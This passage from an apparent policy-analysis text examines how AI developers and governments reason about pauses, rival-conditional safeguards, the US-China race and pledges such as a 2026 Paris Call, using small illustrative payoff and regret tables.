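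A 14-day pause therefore gives very little protection. It could be more useful as a way to learn about k without giving up much. CyberScoop interprets the pause as an attempt to nudge other leading developers to call for a larger halt. For a fair test, Anthropic would have to say beforehand which companies it hoped would follow, what they would do, and by when. If none had followed by that date, Anthropic should lower its estimate of k, at least for delays of this size. Without such a statement, supporters can count almost anything a rival does later as a success.

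### How other developers treat their rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have faced the same problem. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they protect society only if all relevant developers apply them. It added that its adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's split a year later follows much the same reasoning.

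The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets fixed requirements but allows an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce that it is doing so. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

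That last condition prevents a cycle of cuts. Suppose that two companies may each lower their safeguards to match the other's. A small lapse by one permits a cut by the other, which permits a further cut by the first, and so on. If each must keep stronger safeguards than the other, the process stops after one cut, because the company that made it is still the more protective of the two and its rival has no permission to follow. The condition works only if each company can tell how good the other's safeguards are, and each has reasons to overrate its own.

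All three companies list their rivals' conduct as a condition that affects their own. A reviewer should also check whether each company says how it expects its own conduct to affect its rivals. Anthropic comes closest, with its plans to set an example, solve technical problems, and lobby both directly and through industry groups. These are real options, but the policy includes no estimate of their effects.

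### Futures, drivers and deciders

Governments also write plans of this kind, and policy researchers supply scenarios for them. RAND's 2025 report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* describes eight possible futures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. RAND found that much depends on whether AGI development is centralised in a few projects or many actors can build it.

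A government that reads such a report needs to know which of the drivers it can change. For the United States government, a reviewer might sort them like this:

| Driver | Who settles it | What the US government can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal spending on AI and limits on chip exports | The US government | Decide |
| How far China's government backs its own developers | Another actor | Negotiate, deter, or make it more expensive |
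| Whether American companies share their methods or guard them | Other actors | Pass laws, pay or persuade |
| How much computing power AGI requires | Nature | Fund research to find out |
| How centralised development is | All of the above | Influence it through the first three rows |

The driver RAND found most important is the one nobody chooses directly. A plan to "keep AGI development centralised" would be like the hospital's plan to "deploy A with clinician oversight". Even the first row groups several actors together, because Congress appropriates the money and the executive branch sets most export rules. An analyst working for only one of them should treat the other's decisions as part of the environment.

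Another RAND study treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two hospitals that considered sharing their reports. Whether the label fits depends on the payoffs, which in turn depend partly on nature. Take the hospitals' payoffs, and suppose that each country that races also inflicts an expected loss of x on both countries, through accidents or loss of control. The payoffs to the United States are:

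| | China slows down | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States slows down | 3 | −x |
| United States races | 5 − x | 1 − 2x |

The same table applies to China. If x is below 1, racing is better whatever the other country does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If x is between 1 and 2, each country does best by doing the opposite of the other. If x is above 2, slowing down is better whatever the other country does, so each government would prefer it even without an agreement.

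Neither government chooses x, which depends on how AI systems behave and how carefully companies build them. But each government acts on its own estimate of x, and the other can influence that estimate by sharing evidence. Sharing evidence is therefore an option for the United States that a table with only "race" and "slow down" leaves out. The numbers are invented, and real governments also disagree about what winning would be worth. Still, an official who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma is assuming something about x and should state that assumption.

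### Robust decision making for AI policy

Robust decision making seems a natural fit for AI policy, since experts disagree about almost every number in it. Max Reddel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* (2023) for applying this family of methods to AI policy. The work seems to have stopped well short of anything like the Colorado River study. Scenario reports such as RAND's provide a set of futures, but they don't test a list of strategies against thousands of futures to see where each strategy fails.

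The missing part is mainly the relationships, the R in XLRM. The Bureau of Reclamation already had a model of its reservoirs that everyone in the negotiations could use. Nobody has an accepted model of how a pause by one company changes what its rivals do, or how much a year of extra safety research reduces the risk. An analyst could list several competing models and treat the choice among them as an uncertainty, as Lempert and colleagues did for pollution. Analysts would then learn more about which assumptions matter than about which policy is best.

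Even a very small version can be useful. Return to the choice of whether Anthropic should pause, and add a trial pause that continues only if rivals join in:

| Strategy | Rivals would follow | Rivals would not follow | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pause regardless | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Trial pause | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |

The trial has the smallest worst-case regret because it gives up only a little in each future. This assumes that rivals would respond to a short trial as they would to a long pause. If they would follow only a company that had clearly given up its lead, the trial would fail where the full pause would have succeeded, and the table would need a third column for that future. The exercise is useful mainly because it leads reviewers to consider this possibility.

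### Calls for a global halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The statement doesn't say who would impose it. No existing body has authority over every developer in the world, so dozens of governments and companies would each have to decide on the prohibition. As a plan, the statement treats their separate decisions as a single choice.

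Supporters of a statement calling for a halt can fairly answer that it is not a plan. The signers' choice is whether to sign, and they sign in the hope that visible support will make it easier for politicians to act. Many treaties began as demands that nobody yet had the power to meet. This is a good answer if the authors say which politicians they hope to persuade, but it is weaker if they also compare the world after a halt with the world today, as if signers were choosing between the two.

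Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, offers something closer to a plan, because he says how a pause is meant to affect the other party and what to do if it doesn't work. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and to show China that the other side is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. However, the plan still doesn't specify who the first "we" is. Only the US government could both stop American developers and negotiate with China, so the plan begins with a decision that companies and campaigners can urge but not make.

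### "Someone else will build it anyway"

The opposite mistake is to describe AI development as inevitable. This treats the choices of a fairly small number of companies and governments as if nobody controlled them. A speaker who runs one of those companies is also treating one of their own options as part of the environment.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace challenged this view by pointing out that regulation, public disapproval or caution keeps people from pursuing many technologies that would be valuable to someone. She argued that slowing down does not require a worldwide ban, because researchers, companies, funders and governments can each do smaller things that delay dangerous work. She also questioned whether AI development has to be an arms race, since a country has little reason to join a race whose winner is likely to lose control of the result, even if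 others are racing.

Those who think development is inevitable have a serious reply. Most of the technologies that people have held back from promised less money and less military power than AI. There are several capable developers in more than one country, so one that withdraws may change very little. An invented example bears this out. Suppose that five companies each have a 50% chance of building some dangerous system this year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

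1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

If one company withdraws, the chance that another builds the system is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, so "Someone else will build it anyway" is nearly true for that company. But a government with authority over four of the five could lower the chance to 50%, so the claim is false when that government uses it as a reason not to act. The claim can also mislead the single company, because its choice may still affect when the system arrives, how safe it is, and whether the other four feel they have to hurry.

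Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and explains that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". "Infeasible" is a claim about what someone can bring about, and "undesirable" is a claim about whether it would be good. A reader should examine them separately, since anyone who thinks a pause undesirable has less reason to look hard for ways to achieve it. Anthropic cannot bring about a worldwide pause alone, but it can pause its own development, as Amodei recognises when he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The "we" that must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first can hardly be Anthropic, which has no control over what those states build. The nearest option is for governments to restrict chip exports, which might delay those states without preventing them from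 building it first.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so if the United States slowed down alone, it would run out of time. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the risk. They disagree partly about how hard it is to align very capable systems, which is a fact of nature that no actor can decide.

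### An exercise: the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised to have AI systems tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

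Suppose a minister in one of the signing countries writes, "Through the Paris Call, we will ensure that independent experts test the most powerful AI models." Readers may want to try the three steps before looking at the table.

| Actor | What it can do | What it can only hope for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The minister's government | Propose a law on testing for models sold in its own country, and pay for a testing body | That its parliament passes the law, and that developers comply instead of leaving the market |
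| A company that signed | Have outsiders test its own models, and report its own incidents | That other signers report theirs |
| Google or Meta | The same, without signing | That rivals do not gain by testing less |
| The United States or China | Regulate the developers in its own territory | That the other does the same |

The group the minister calls "we" cannot ensure what the minister promises. Several of the most powerful models come from companies or countries that did not sign, and even a signer may decide that a test is not "appropriate", because nobody else has the job of deciding. Google did not sign, but it can still test its models and may do so if customers start to ask for the results, so it would be just as careless to conclude that its models will go untested.

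The third step is to ask what signing changes. If a signer publishes good test results, its rivals may feel pressure to match them. If signers do very little and still get credit, governments may feel less need to legislate. The wording allows both outcomes. A better sentence for the minister would be: "By June, my department will introduce a bill requiring an independent test of every model above a stated size before it is sold here, and will ask the other five governments to do the same."
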